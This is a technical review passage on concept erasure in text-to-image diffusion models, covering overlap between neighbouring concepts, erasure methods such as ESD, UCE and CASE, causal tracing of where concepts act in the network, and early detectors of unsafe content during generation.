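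Separate points have no volume, so the definition adds everything within a distance ρ of the region and calls the result $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The overlap coefficient of a target u is then the share of its enlarged region that also belongs to other concepts:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

κ is zero if the target shares none of its region and one if it shares all of it. Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimated κ from samples. They ran the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word, and counted how many of the target's 50 vectors lay within ρ of any vector from a neighbour. They set ρ to the median distance between the target's own vectors. The estimate was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat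 and 0.27 for castle.

The overlap depends heavily on the neighbours. For "dog" they were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, so a large overlap is unsurprising. For "horse", prompts about mares alone covered 78 percent of the target's vectors, while donkeys covered 41 percent and zebras 30 percent. Most of the neighbours for "castle", such as palaces and cathedrals, are different kinds of building. But whether the neighbours are kinds of the target does not fully explain the coefficient. Cobras are snakes and hatchbacks are cars, yet the estimate was 0.37 for snake and 0.83 for car.

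The values also depend on the measurement step. At step 10 instead of step 25, the estimate for "castle" was 0.77, about the same as for the animals, so it was not a clear exception. The ranking of the targets was nearly the same at both steps.

Every sentence in the estimate names its concept, so the measured region for "horse" contains no vectors from indirect prompts, such as those about jockeys. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the word "horse" and its usual context produce the same pattern inside the denoiser. Because cross-attention draws on the text embedding, "horse" and "mare" may be close together only because CLIP gives them similar embeddings.

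### A lower bound on the damage

Wang and colleagues use the overlap coefficient, κ, to derive a limit that applies to any erasure method. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be an upper limit on how far, on average, the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. They claim that if κ is large, ε and γ cannot both be small.

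The derivation begins with a smoothness assumption. If a prompt's activation vector moves by a distance d, the probability that its picture contains the target changes by at most L·d, where L is a constant. Take a prompt that produced the target with certainty before the edit. Afterwards the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. The edit must therefore have moved the prompt's activation vector by at least

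$$\Delta=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Next, suppose that a share κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that the edit moves everything in the overlap by at least Δ. Even if all the other prompts stay exactly where they were, the average movement over prompts for other concepts is at least κΔ. Since γ is at least as large as this average,

$$\gamma\;\geq\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

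The researchers estimated L at 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts in the unedited model. If ε is 0.05, the edit has to move the target's activations by 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. The lower bound on the disturbance is then 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castle and 0.89 × 5.5 ≈ 4.9 for dog. The bound is about three times as large for dog, but the actual disturbances may differ by more or less than that.

The step from overlap to prompts has serious problems. The coefficient κ is a share of the target's region, but the derivation requires a share of the prompts for other concepts. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the second share is at least as large as the first, which seems unlikely to hold across a whole vocabulary. Their list has 64 labels besides "dog", and five of those are its neighbours. Even if every prompt for those five fell in the overlap, they would make up only 8 percent of the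 prompts for other concepts, whereas κ is 89 percent. The assumption is more plausible when averaging over only the neighbours, as the experiments do.

An edit also probably doesn't have to move a neighbour's activations just because they lie near the target's. If one prompt always produces a horse and a prompt for a donkey never does, the probability of a horse differs by one between them, so by the smoothness assumption their activations are at least 1/L apart. Erasure has to move the horse's activations by only (1 − ε)/L, which is less, so the assumption leaves room to remove horses without disturbing donkeys. Prompts for mares do produce horses, so their activations can lie among those of other horse prompts. But a model that has really unlearned horses should not be able to draw mares either.

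γ also measures movement inside the network rather than damage to pictures. Smoothness limits how much harm a given movement can do, but the movement may do none. When ESD and STEREO erased "dog", they moved the neighbours' activations by similar average distances, 235 and 257, but ESD kept 94 percent of the neighbours and STEREO kept 2 percent.

Wang and colleagues also report that STEREO's results match the bound closely. Here they used a much smaller L, about 0.0034, calculated by dividing κ(1 − ε) by the movement measured in the same STEREO runs. This L gives a bound of about 253 for dog, close to the measured 257, but they had chosen L to produce that agreement. The comparison can still test whether L is the same for all targets, as the theory requires. For STEREO, the five targets gave values between 0.0032 and 0.0035, while for the other four methods the values varied by 24 to 57 percent.

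Even STEREO's consistency depends on combining measurements from two layers. The researchers measured overlap in the middle of the U-Net and movement in a later layer. They had also estimated overlap in the later layer, and those values were quite different, such as 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those estimates, L ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

The bound therefore does not prove that a model that loses horses must also lose donkeys. Measurements on real methods are better evidence that erasure and preservation conflict. STEREO's damage followed the overlap exactly across the five main targets, from 32 percent of neighbours kept for castle down to 2 percent for dog. The relationship was much weaker across the five additional targets, where the share of neighbours kept, averaged over the four methods, fell only from 65 percent for snake to 59 percent for car.

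### Text encoders and newer models

Overlap in the denoiser is weak evidence about visual concepts if it merely reflects overlap in the text embedding. To test this, Wang and colleagues applied their estimator to two text encoders. In the CLIP embeddings of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, nine of ten concepts had an overlap of 1.0 and castle had 0. In SDXL's denoiser, the overlap was 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven. The denoiser, or the matrices through which the text enters it, seems to separate concepts that CLIP places together.

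The estimated overlap was zero for all five main targets with T5, the token-level text encoder in FLUX.1. The estimator counts overlap only with concepts whose average vectors are close enough to qualify as neighbours. At T5's final layer, even the closest candidates, such as "puppy" for "dog", were too far away, so the result had to be zero. The researchers compare these zeros with the high values from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose denoiser has never received input from T5. They present the comparison as descriptive and make no claim about where overlap comes from.

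The trade-off also appears in newer models. On SDXL, ESD kept 91 percent of neighbours for "cat", 85 percent for "castle" and 77 percent for "dog". The overlap estimates predict this order, although three targets would fall into it by chance one time in six. The overlap estimate for "castle" was 0.72 on SDXL and 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a concept's overlap depends on the model.

On FLUX.1, ESD kept only 36 to 41 percent of the neighbours but more than 95 percent of the controls. For dogs, ESD erased the name about equally well on all three models, but it kept 94 percent of the neighbours on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 36 percent on FLUX.1. The training settings differed between models, which may explain some of this gap. Wang and colleagues could not test whether the damage on FLUX.1 depends on overlap, because the estimator gave values near one on that model even for an aeroplane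 and a teapot.

Wang and colleagues used only objects as targets and state that they did not test harmful content, artistic styles or identities. Concepts close to nudity might include swimwear, classical statues and medical pictures, and these results don't show how much of its ability to generate them a model would lose if it unlearned nudity.

### Training on pairs of sentences

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers train the edited model, and Pham and colleagues think better training could reduce it. In their experiment, Stable Diffusion still drew churches after they added noise to the embedding of "a photo of church". "Cassette player" tolerated somewhat less noise. At a noise ratio of 0.3, the object was among the classifier's top five predictions for 91 percent of the church pictures and 74 percent of the cassette player pictures. At 0.5, the figures were 54 and 37 percent.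 Since many embeddings lead to the same object, they argue that researchers should train the erasure on many of them instead of one.

The obvious way is plain augmentation, which adds varied sentences about the target and trains the model to treat them all like one neutral substitute. But a sentence such as "Henry Cavill waving" also contains a wave, and this training erases the wave together with the actor. Pham and colleagues instead put the same context on both sides. If k is the context, c the target and c* the substitute, training minimises

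$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,k+c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,k+c^*)\rVert^2$$

where k + c stands for the embedding of a prompt that combines the context with the target, and θ* for the weights of the original model. The edited model learns to respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as the original would to the same sentence with a substitute for the name. Only the name differs between the two sides, so the training has no reason to remove the waving. A language model supplied the contexts, usually 20 for each target.

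The researchers tested this by erasing five objects at once: cassette player, church, garbage truck, parachute and French horn. The table shows the share of pictures in which the erased object was absent from the classifier's top five predictions, and the share in which other objects were still among them. The AP method searches for the concepts most sensitive to an erasure and protects them.

| Method | Training prompts | Erased objects absent (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
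|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| ESD | Name only | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| ESD | Plain augmentation | 95.8 | 48.4 |
| ESD | Paired contexts | 82.1 | 91.2 |
| AP | Name only | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| AP | Plain augmentation | 95.7 | 63.6 |
| AP | Paired contexts | 83.6 | 92.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | Its usual prompts | 99.0 | 60.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Paired contexts | 97.4 | 91.6 |

Plain augmentation improves erasure but worsens preservation. Paired contexts erase somewhat less than plain augmentation but preserve far more. For ESD and AP, they improve both erasure and preservation over training on the name alone. AdvUnlearn lost less than two points of erasure and gained 31 points of preservation, which is hard to describe as movement along a fixed trade-off.

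However, the other objects were a chain saw, a gas pump, a golf ball, a fish and a dog, none of which resembles a church. Wang and colleagues would class these as controls, and most methods in their study preserved controls well. Pham and colleagues did not check whether the model could still draw a chapel or a mosque after it had unlearned churches. Their results show that much of the damage to unrelated objects is avoidable, but not whether paired contexts also protect similar objects.

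Their celebrity experiment comes closer to an answer because the concepts to preserve were other celebrities. The researchers erased ten people at once and had a vision-language model score each celebrity's likeness in the pictures from 0 to 100. With paired contexts, ESD's score for the erased people fell from 12 to 6, and its score for the others rose from 32 to 46. AP also improved on both. For ACE, another method that retrains the denoiser, the score for the erased people fell from 29 to 14, while the score for the others fell by less than two points. These gains ease the trade-off among similar concepts, but ESD's score of 46 for the people it was meant to preserve is still poor.

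Other results look more like a trade-off between erasure and preservation. On the five objects with paired contexts, erasure rose from 65 to 95 percent for AGE, which chooses the substitutes for erased concepts more carefully, but preservation fell from 94 to 76 percent. ACE gained six percentage points of erasure on the same objects and lost 18 points of preservation.

UCE has no training sentences, so the researchers mixed a tiny amount of related embeddings, such as that of "a man", into the embedding of the celebrity's name. When they used random noise instead, the method preserved other celebrities better and erased the targets only slightly less well, so the benefit in this variant doesn't seem to depend on meaningful context.

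Training with paired contexts, which used sentences that included a setting, also improved erasure for objects in fuller scenes but weakened it when the prompt was just the object's name in a simple phrase. With these simple prompts, the erased object was absent from 93 percent of pictures after ordinary ESD training on the five objects, but from only 69 percent after training with paired contexts.

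Prompts that leave out the name are the best test of whether training on contexts affects the visual concept. Pham and colleagues tried this with the video game character Mario, using prompts that only describe him. Ordinary ESD had a resemblance score of 49 on these prompts, compared with 10 on the bare name. Adding paired contexts raised ESD's score on the descriptions to 59 and also made UCE and ACE worse, but it improved AP, from 38 to 34, and AGE, from 15 to 9. Every training sentence contained the name "Mario", so the method covered a wider range of sentences that use the name but did not reliably break the connection between his description and his picture.

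Two other papers from 2026 also report better trade-offs between erasing a concept and preserving others. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* uses the denoiser's guidance signal to find and protect concepts close to the target. It reports robust erasure with no loss on other concepts. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* reports the best trade-off among the methods it compares for celebrities, styles and characters, but only matches an earlier method for nudity. These results suggest that the limits of today's methods are not fixed, at least for some kinds of concept.

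### Broader and narrower names

Whether a method has damaged a neighbour or done its job depends on what the erased word covers. Wang and colleagues count it as damage if a model that has unlearned "dog" can no longer draw a beagle. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, take the opposite view, that erasing "vehicle" should also erase cars and red cars. By this standard, STEREO's 2 percent on the neighbours of "dog" is nearly perfect.

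Saha and colleagues built a hierarchy from 79 everyday objects in 11 broad categories. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They tested six methods, including UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn, on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Erasing a broad category had little effect on most of its members. The unedited model's pictures from prompts for particular vehicles counted as vehicles 96 percent of the time, and after "vehicle" was erased the share was still between 92 and 95 percent for all six methods. Results for animals, food and furniture were similar. The share for kitchen items fell further, from 95 percent to around 60. In the researchers' examples, the edited models no longer drew food when asked for "food" but still drew a large pizza when asked for one.

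Narrower names also produced the erased object, though less often. When the researchers erased a single object, the edited models still drew it for 23 to 35 percent of the prompts that named it or a variant with added attributes, compared with about 92 percent before. In one example, every method suppressed "bird" but not "red bird". Accuracy on concepts the edits should have left alone fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent, and fell most for those closest to the target. After the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

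Erasing all 63 variants of "couch" at once did not stop the models from producing couches. Erasing them one after another worked considerably better.

"Nudity" and "violence" are broad terms like "vehicle", and much of what they cover has its own names. This may partly explain why UCE hardly reduced nudity in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. To remove such a category, an edit would also have to reach the narrower descriptions. A score for neighbouring concepts is useful only if someone has first decided which of them the model should keep.

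## Comparing the text embedding with cross-attention inside the denoiser

The overlap between horses and mares could come from CLIP or from the denoiser. Researchers can separate the two contributions by comparing the text embedding with what happens in the cross-attention layers. The earliest studies of these layers mapped them.

### What a word's heat map shows

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned the cross-attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0 into a heat map for each word. A cross-attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own set of weights. DAAM, their method, takes the weights for one word from every head, layer and time step, enlarges them to the size of the picture and adds them up. The heat of word k at pixel (x, y) is

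$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde{A}_k^{(t,\ell,h)}[x,y]$$

where Ã is the enlarged grid of weights from time step t, layer ℓ and head h.

To check the heat maps, the researchers generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with swapped nouns, then outlined by hand the objects that the nouns named. In each map, they kept every pixel with at least 40 percent of the map's highest value. The area shared by the kept pixels and the hand-outlined object, divided by the total area the two covered, averaged 61 percent for ordinary captions and 58 percent for captions with swapped nouns. Marking the whole picture as the object would have scored about 20 percent.

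The maps also showed that a word's influence can spread well beyond the thing it describes. For a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the heat for "rusty" covered much of the scene. When Tang and colleagues kept the layout fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too.

A heat map of this kind exists only for words in the prompt. If "villagers gather under the steeple for a wedding" produces a church, there is no map for "church". The weights at each position must also add up to one across the tokens, so where the church forms, some token must receive weight, perhaps "steeple" or "wedding". The map therefore can't show whether that token's embedding supplied the church or the denoiser added it because weddings often take place in churches.

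Later methods improve the maps without removing this limit. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) builds on a method that selects the heads most relevant to a concept instead of using all heads equally, but that method measures relevance with words for the concept. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) maps concepts that the prompt leaves out by adding tokens to FLUX for words such as "dragon" or "sky". These tokens receive information from the picture but send none back, so they do not change what the model draws. The map shows how closely the vector at each position in the picture matches the vector of each added word.

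Helbling and colleagues tested the method on photographs, where it located objects better than 11 other methods. Since no prompt had produced the photographs, this is decent evidence that FLUX's picture-side activations contain information about objects that did not come from a caption. But the analyst still has to supply the words, and they compete for each position, so a map shows which word on the list fits best, even if none fits well.

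### Corrupting the caption and repairing one layer

An attention map shows where a word has weight, which is different from showing that a layer matters to the picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested the second question with causal tracing, a technique that other researchers had used to look for facts in language models. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three runs:

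1. In the clean run, the model draws a caption such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the activations of a single layer from the clean run at every time step.

If the style comes back in the third run, the copied layer was enough to restore it. To measure this for many pictures, Basu and colleagues used the CLIP score, which is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. The effect of layer a is

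$$\left|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_a^{\text{restored}},\text{caption})-\mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}},\text{caption})\,\right|$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so in practice they compared layers by the first term alone. They counted a layer as causal if its score passed a threshold, which they set with the help of human judgements on ten prompts per attribute. The captions covered objects, artistic styles, colours and actions.

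The study divided the U-Net into 70 layers. The causal layers were scattered across the network, with more in its second half, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. One cross-attention layer in the middle could restore an action, but most cross-attention layers restored nothing. Much of the effect came from self-attention layers and ResNet blocks, which process the image without receiving the text directly.

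Basu and colleagues describe these layers as places where the model stores knowledge, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. In the clean run, every layer that processes the picture handles a half-finished house in Van Gogh's style. Copying a layer's activations into the corrupted run at every denoising step gives that run much of the information in the finished image. A layer can therefore pass this test because it carried the style during the clean run, even if the model's knowledge of Van Gogh is stored elsewhere.

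Carrying information about the object may still be what matters for whether the picture needs the word. In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored layer. When they restored a particular ResNet block early in the U-Net, the object named in the caption still appeared in the examples they show, so one block's activations can determine the object without help from the text in later layers. But those activations came from a run that had the caption. The experiment shows that an object can persist without its name once it is in the picture, but it does not show whether the denoiser could have introduced the object without the name.

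### One decisive layer, and what an edit there misses

By contrast, only one of the 24 layers that Basu and colleagues tested in the CLIP text encoder restored the picture. This was the first self-attention layer, and it worked only at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". The result was the same for all four attributes.

The design of the test may favour an early layer. At every layer of CLIP, each token draws on earlier tokens but not later ones. A repair in the first layer therefore reaches the rest of the caption, whereas a repair in the tenth comes after the later tokens have absorbed the noise. But editing confirmed that the first layer is a useful place to intervene. Basu and colleagues used an exact solution, similar in form to UCE's, to change one matrix in that layer so that the erased name gives the output of a substitute. The edit took less than a second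 and worked about as well as methods that retrain the U-Net. The same edit in any of the other self-attention layers had no useful effect.

The edit also worked on some descriptions that left out the name, including one of a tormented Dutch artist. It failed on "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh". After the researchers replaced "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal", prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. These are single examples rather than measured rates, but they are consistent with the case where prompts about jockeys bring back a horse. Basu and colleagues point out that the edit does not remove the concept from the U-Net.

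The decisive layer also does not exist in every model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer models. They found the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder. They found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They suggest that such a layer arises only when a model relies on a single CLIP encoder. In the U-Nets, about 5 percent of the layers were causal in SDXL, and none had a strong effect in DeepFloyd.

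The 2024 study therefore added a test that works in the opposite direction. The experimenters give the normal prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", to most cross-attention layers and a prompt without the artist's name to a few neighbouring layers. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers were enough to control style, and a different pair controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 such layers, three were enough for style and five for objects. Five people compared pictures from before and after the change and agreed in 93 percent of cases that the attribute had changed.

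This result need not contradict the 2023 finding that most cross-attention layers restore nothing, because the two tests measure different things. Restoring a layer tests whether its activations are enough to bring the style back, while withholding the name tests whether the layer's text input is necessary. Both results make sense if the name acts mainly through a few cross-attention layers, and the self-attention layers and ResNet blocks then carry the style forward. On this reading, the 2024 test shows where the word enters the denoiser but gives little evidence about where the model stores the visual content the word evokes.

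The cross-attention layers that control a concept vary with the model and the concept. In DeepFloyd, the layers for "the British Monarch" were different from those for "the President of the United States". Editing these layers also worked poorly. The edits redirected only the last token of the name, and Basu and colleagues think that T5, a text encoder that reads in both directions, spreads information about the name over other tokens too.

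Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, found similar variety in three transformer models. They scored each block by how much the tokens that name a concept add to the picture's vectors, then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt. In PixArt-α, withholding the name from 4 of 28 blocks removed the style of about 80 percent of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's style required withholding it from around 12. In FLUX, animals were harder to suppress this way than celebrities or copyrighted characters, which suggests that animal names act through more blocks. Because the scores depend on the tokens that name a concept, this method also could not locate a concept that no word names.

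A single location is therefore a poor target for erasure. Editing the text encoder changes the embedding a name produces, but the denoiser can still draw the concept. If only one layer of the U-Net is edited, other layers can restore the concept on their own. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Finding DoRI*, which studied individual training pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorised. They found that different text embeddings could lead to the same picture through quite different activations, and that methods for locating the responsible weights disagreed with one another. A concept such as "church" is much broader than one memorised picture, so its activations might have more in common or less.

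### Six prompts, two sets of directions

An editor can look for a set of directions at every cross-attention layer instead of looking for one place. Moon and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to take those directions from the text embedding or from the activations inside the denoiser. They ran the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three artists, three cartoon or film characters and three celebrities.

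For each of these nine concepts, they wrote six short anchor prompts, such as "Pikachu", "a photo of Pikachu" and "a portrait of Pikachu". Each prompt gives one text vector. To get the activation vectors, they ran each prompt from ten random starting latents for ten denoising steps and, at each step, averaged the cross-attention output over all positions in the picture. This gives 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 activation vectors per layer for each concept.

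They then reduced each collection to a basis, meaning a set of directions that spans a subspace. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, ranks directions by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for, and the researchers kept the highest-ranked ones up to 95 percent. Finally, they trained a probe on the part of each vector that lies within the subspace. If the columns of V are the chosen directions and x is a text embedding or an activation vector, the probe estimates the probability that the prompt concerns the target as

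$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}V^{\top}x+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The positive examples were the six anchor prompts. The negative examples put nine other concepts of the same kind, such as Snoopy and Mario, into the same six templates.

The test prompts came from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and described the target in more varied and natural sentences. The table shows recall, the share of these prompts in which the probe detected the target.

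| Basis | Vectors used | Artists (%) | Characters (%) | Celebrities (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 6 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 12.0 |
| Activations | 6 | 58.0 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 64.3 |
| Activations | 60 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Activations | 600 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

The activations gave more than five times the recall of the text embedding. The activation probe had a hundred times as many vectors to work with. To test whether this explained the difference, Moon and colleagues rebuilt the activation basis from a random sample of only six vectors, and recall hardly changed. Both methods also used the same anchors, negative examples, type of classifier and 95 percent threshold.

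However, they don't report how often the probes gave false positives. A probe that labelled every prompt "Pikachu" would have perfect recall, and one that rarely used the label would have low recall even if it ranked the prompts well. Training used nine times as many negative prompts as positive ones, which could have made the probes use the label too rarely, possibly to different degrees. Testing both probes on new sentences about Snoopy would show how much of the gap in recall comes from better recognition.

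The text probe is also a weak baseline because it used one vector per prompt, while the denoiser receives a vector for every token. If most of the test prompts contain the concept's name, as prompts about cartoon characters and celebrities usually do, a simple search for a word such as "Pikachu" would beat both probes. The text embedding evidently contains the information, but summarising it in one vector made the name hard to detect in a longer prompt.

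The text embedding contains all the information about the prompt that the activations contain, because the denoiser computes them from that embedding and a random starting latent that does not depend on the prompt. But the denoiser can rearrange the information so that a simple probe finds it, and cross-attention is well suited to this. Positions where Pikachu is forming can put most of their attention weight on the token "Pikachu" and little on the rest of the sentence, so the output resembles that of "a photo of Pikachu" even when the sentence is long. The probe may then be detecting only the name, like the invented church probe.

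The result is therefore good evidence that cross-attention activations vary less than a summary of the text embedding when the phrasing around a name changes, but only weak evidence that the pattern would hold without the name. A stronger test would use prompts that describe Pikachu without naming it.

### From directions to an edit

Moon and colleagues used the activation basis to build an erasure method called Cross-Attention Subspace Erasure (CASE). For each cross-attention layer, they collect activations for the concept to remove and for related concepts to keep, and find a subspace for each set. The matrix P_F projects a vector onto the first, the forget subspace, and P_R projects a vector onto the second, the retain subspace.

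The simplest edit would be I − P_F, where I is the identity matrix. It deletes everything that lies in the forget subspace, including anything that Pikachu shares with Snoopy. Moon and colleagues instead look for the matrix E that is as close as possible to I − P_F while leaving every vector in the retain subspace unchanged. This condition fixes what E does inside the retain subspace. Outside it, nothing prevents E from doing exactly what I − P_F does, so

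$$E=P_R+(I-P_F)(I-P_R)=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

The method then replaces the layer's key and value matrices with E·W_K and E·W_V. This requires no training and does not slow image generation.

The order of multiplication makes this quite different from UCE, whose correction depends on how closely a word's embedding resembles the erased word's. With no retain subspace, CASE turns the value vector of any token x into

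$$W_V x-P_F W_V x$$

The amount removed depends on what the token would have contributed to the picture's activations, regardless of which word it is. If "drawbridge" and "castle" push the activations in a common direction, erasing castles also removes that part of what "drawbridge" contributes. In a layer with a single head and fixed attention weights, removing the forget subspace from the value vectors would remove it completely from the output, which is a weighted average of those vectors. With several heads, the removal is only approximate. It is less clear why the same directions should work for the keys, which determine the attention weights and never appear in the output. The published ablations don't separate the effect of changing the keys from that of changing the values.

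A small example shows the cost of protecting related concepts. Suppose the forget subspace is a single direction f and the retain subspace a single direction r, both of length one, with f·r = 0.6. Then

$$Ef=f-f\left(1-0.6^2\right)=0.36f$$

so 36 percent of the unwanted direction survives. If the two directions were at right angles, none of it would. This is the same conflict between leakage and damage that appeared with horses and donkeys, now in a form where one can calculate it for any pair of directions.

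The table compares CASE with UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give the share of pictures, generated from 10,000 prompts per concept, in which a detector found the target. The last three show how well the model still drew related concepts.

| Target | Target found: unedited (%) | UCE (%) | CASE (%) | Related concepts: unedited (%) | UCE (%) | CASE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
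| Artists | 65.5 | 37.2 | 20.7 | 63.6 | 14.0 | 60.1 |
| Characters | 85.5 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 66.3 | 48.2 | 59.8 |
| Celebrities | 68.5 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 60.7 |
| Nudity | 37.7 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 40.2 |

For characters and celebrities, CASE removes less of the target than UCE but does much less damage. When the researchers built the edit from text embeddings instead of activations, the average rate for the target rose from 13.9 to 39.2 percent, while related concepts were preserved about equally well. This comparison supports the activation basis more directly than the probes do, because it is based on generated images. However, it changes both the basis and the place where the edit is applied. Directions in the text embedding can only act on the text before it enters the key and value matrices, whereas CASE acts on their outputs.

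Moon and colleagues also tried more varied anchors for Pikachu, replacing the six templates with up to 50 natural sentences. The text-based edit then suppressed the character better but damaged other characters more. The activation-based edit needed only a few such sentences, and it preserved other characters better as they added more. Its advantage also appeared on SDXL and FLUX.1, where they tested only characters. On both models, the text-based edit barely reduced the target over much of the range of settings they tried, while the activation-based edit clearly reduced it.

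In one ablation, the researchers collected activations from a run with only one denoising step. The edit then did almost nothing, and the target still appeared in 74.1 percent of pictures. The useful directions seem to emerge only once the picture has begun to take shape, which could mean that they reflect visual content. But attention may also be spread thinly over the prompt while the latent is pure noise and focus on the name only later. In that case, the directions would still come mostly from the name.

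### The result for unsafe content

CASE reduced detected nudity from 37.7 to 1.6 percent, the lowest rate of the eight methods compared. SAFREE, which filters the prompt's embedding while the model runs, was next at 5.7 percent. Attempts to bring nudity back succeeded less often against CASE than against most of the other methods, though some still worked.

The probing experiment does not explain this success, because it covered artists, characters and celebrities but not unsafe content. The nudity edit also used different prompts. Six templates built around the word would not have suited it, so Moon and colleagues used 50 I2P prompts that often lead to inappropriate pictures. Those prompts were already varied, and the Pikachu experiment showed that varied anchors strengthen a text-based edit too. CASE had no text-based version for nudity, so the closest comparison is CURE, a similar method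 that works with text embeddings and left the rate at 26.3 percent.

The edit had no retain subspace either, since the researchers saw no natural set of concepts to protect. The calculation that finds the forget subspace does not contrast nudity with anything, so it keeps whatever directions are prominent in the activations of the 50 prompts. Some of these may stand for people, skin or a style of painting. For the other categories, the retain prompts protect what the target has in common with similar concepts, but the edit for nudity removes these shared features too.

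The score for related concepts fell by a third, from 60.9 to 40.2 percent. This score measures how well the model draws concepts whose names lie near the target in CLIP's embedding space. With retain prompts, the other three categories lost between one and seven points. Retention also dropped sharply in a test on Pikachu without retain prompts, and Moon and colleagues conclude that such an edit removes a broad direction rather than the intended concept alone. CASE only narrowly beat UCE on nudity, by 0.608 to 0.593, on a combined score for suppression, retention, resistance to attack and picture quality.

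The edit suppressed nudity without breaking the model. For ordinary captions, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose only from 13.2 to 14.3. Directions found with 50 prompts from one collection suppressed nudity across 10,000 prompts from another, so the two sets must produce something in common in the cross-attention layers. UCE's failures on indirect wording would have suggested less overlap. To show that the common part is specific to nudity, an experimenter could remove a subspace of the same size, found with prompts about clothed people, and check how much nudity disappears.

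UCE roughly halved nudity here but hardly changed it in the benchmark's original study, which used a different detector and erased other unsafe content at the same time. The measured differences between methods may therefore depend partly on the detector and the setup.

CASE changes only the matrices through which text enters the U-Net. It leaves the self-attention layers and ResNet blocks unchanged, and some of these could restore an object on their own in the causal tracing experiments. If an unsafe shape is already forming in the latent, they may be able to complete it with little input from the text.

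## Detecting and steering unsafe content in unfinished pictures

Since 2025, several groups have built detectors that let a generator's operator stop an unsafe picture before it is finished, mainly because stopping after ten steps takes less computation than finishing the picture and discarding it. Their results can also help show whether a model represents unsafe content apart from the prompt, depending on what the detector measures. Early in the process, a detector could be responding to the first traces of an unsafe picture, or only to the effect of an unsafe prompt on the denoiser.

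### Three detectors

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced In-Generation Detection in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. A small neural network takes all of the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50 and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained the network on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with plain descriptions. They also tested it on prompts it had not seen in training, from the web forum 4chan and the Lexica gallery.

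Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, built a detector, Wukong, that takes the activations entering the last cross-attention layer of SDXL's U-Net at step 10. It reuses that layer's query and key matrices but replaces the prompt with seven fixed words, such as "violence" and "sexual", and measures how well each position in the picture matches each word. Newly trained layers turn the result into a probability for each of seven kinds of unsafe content. Replacing the matching with a simple average over positions made the detector clearly worse.

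To train Wukong, Liu and colleagues had a language model write 7,640 prompts for unsafe scenes and made ten pictures from each. A vision-language model labelled each picture. The researchers tested Wukong on held-out prompts from this set, on I2P, and on CoPro, which contains unsafe prompts and copies of them with the unsafe terms replaced.

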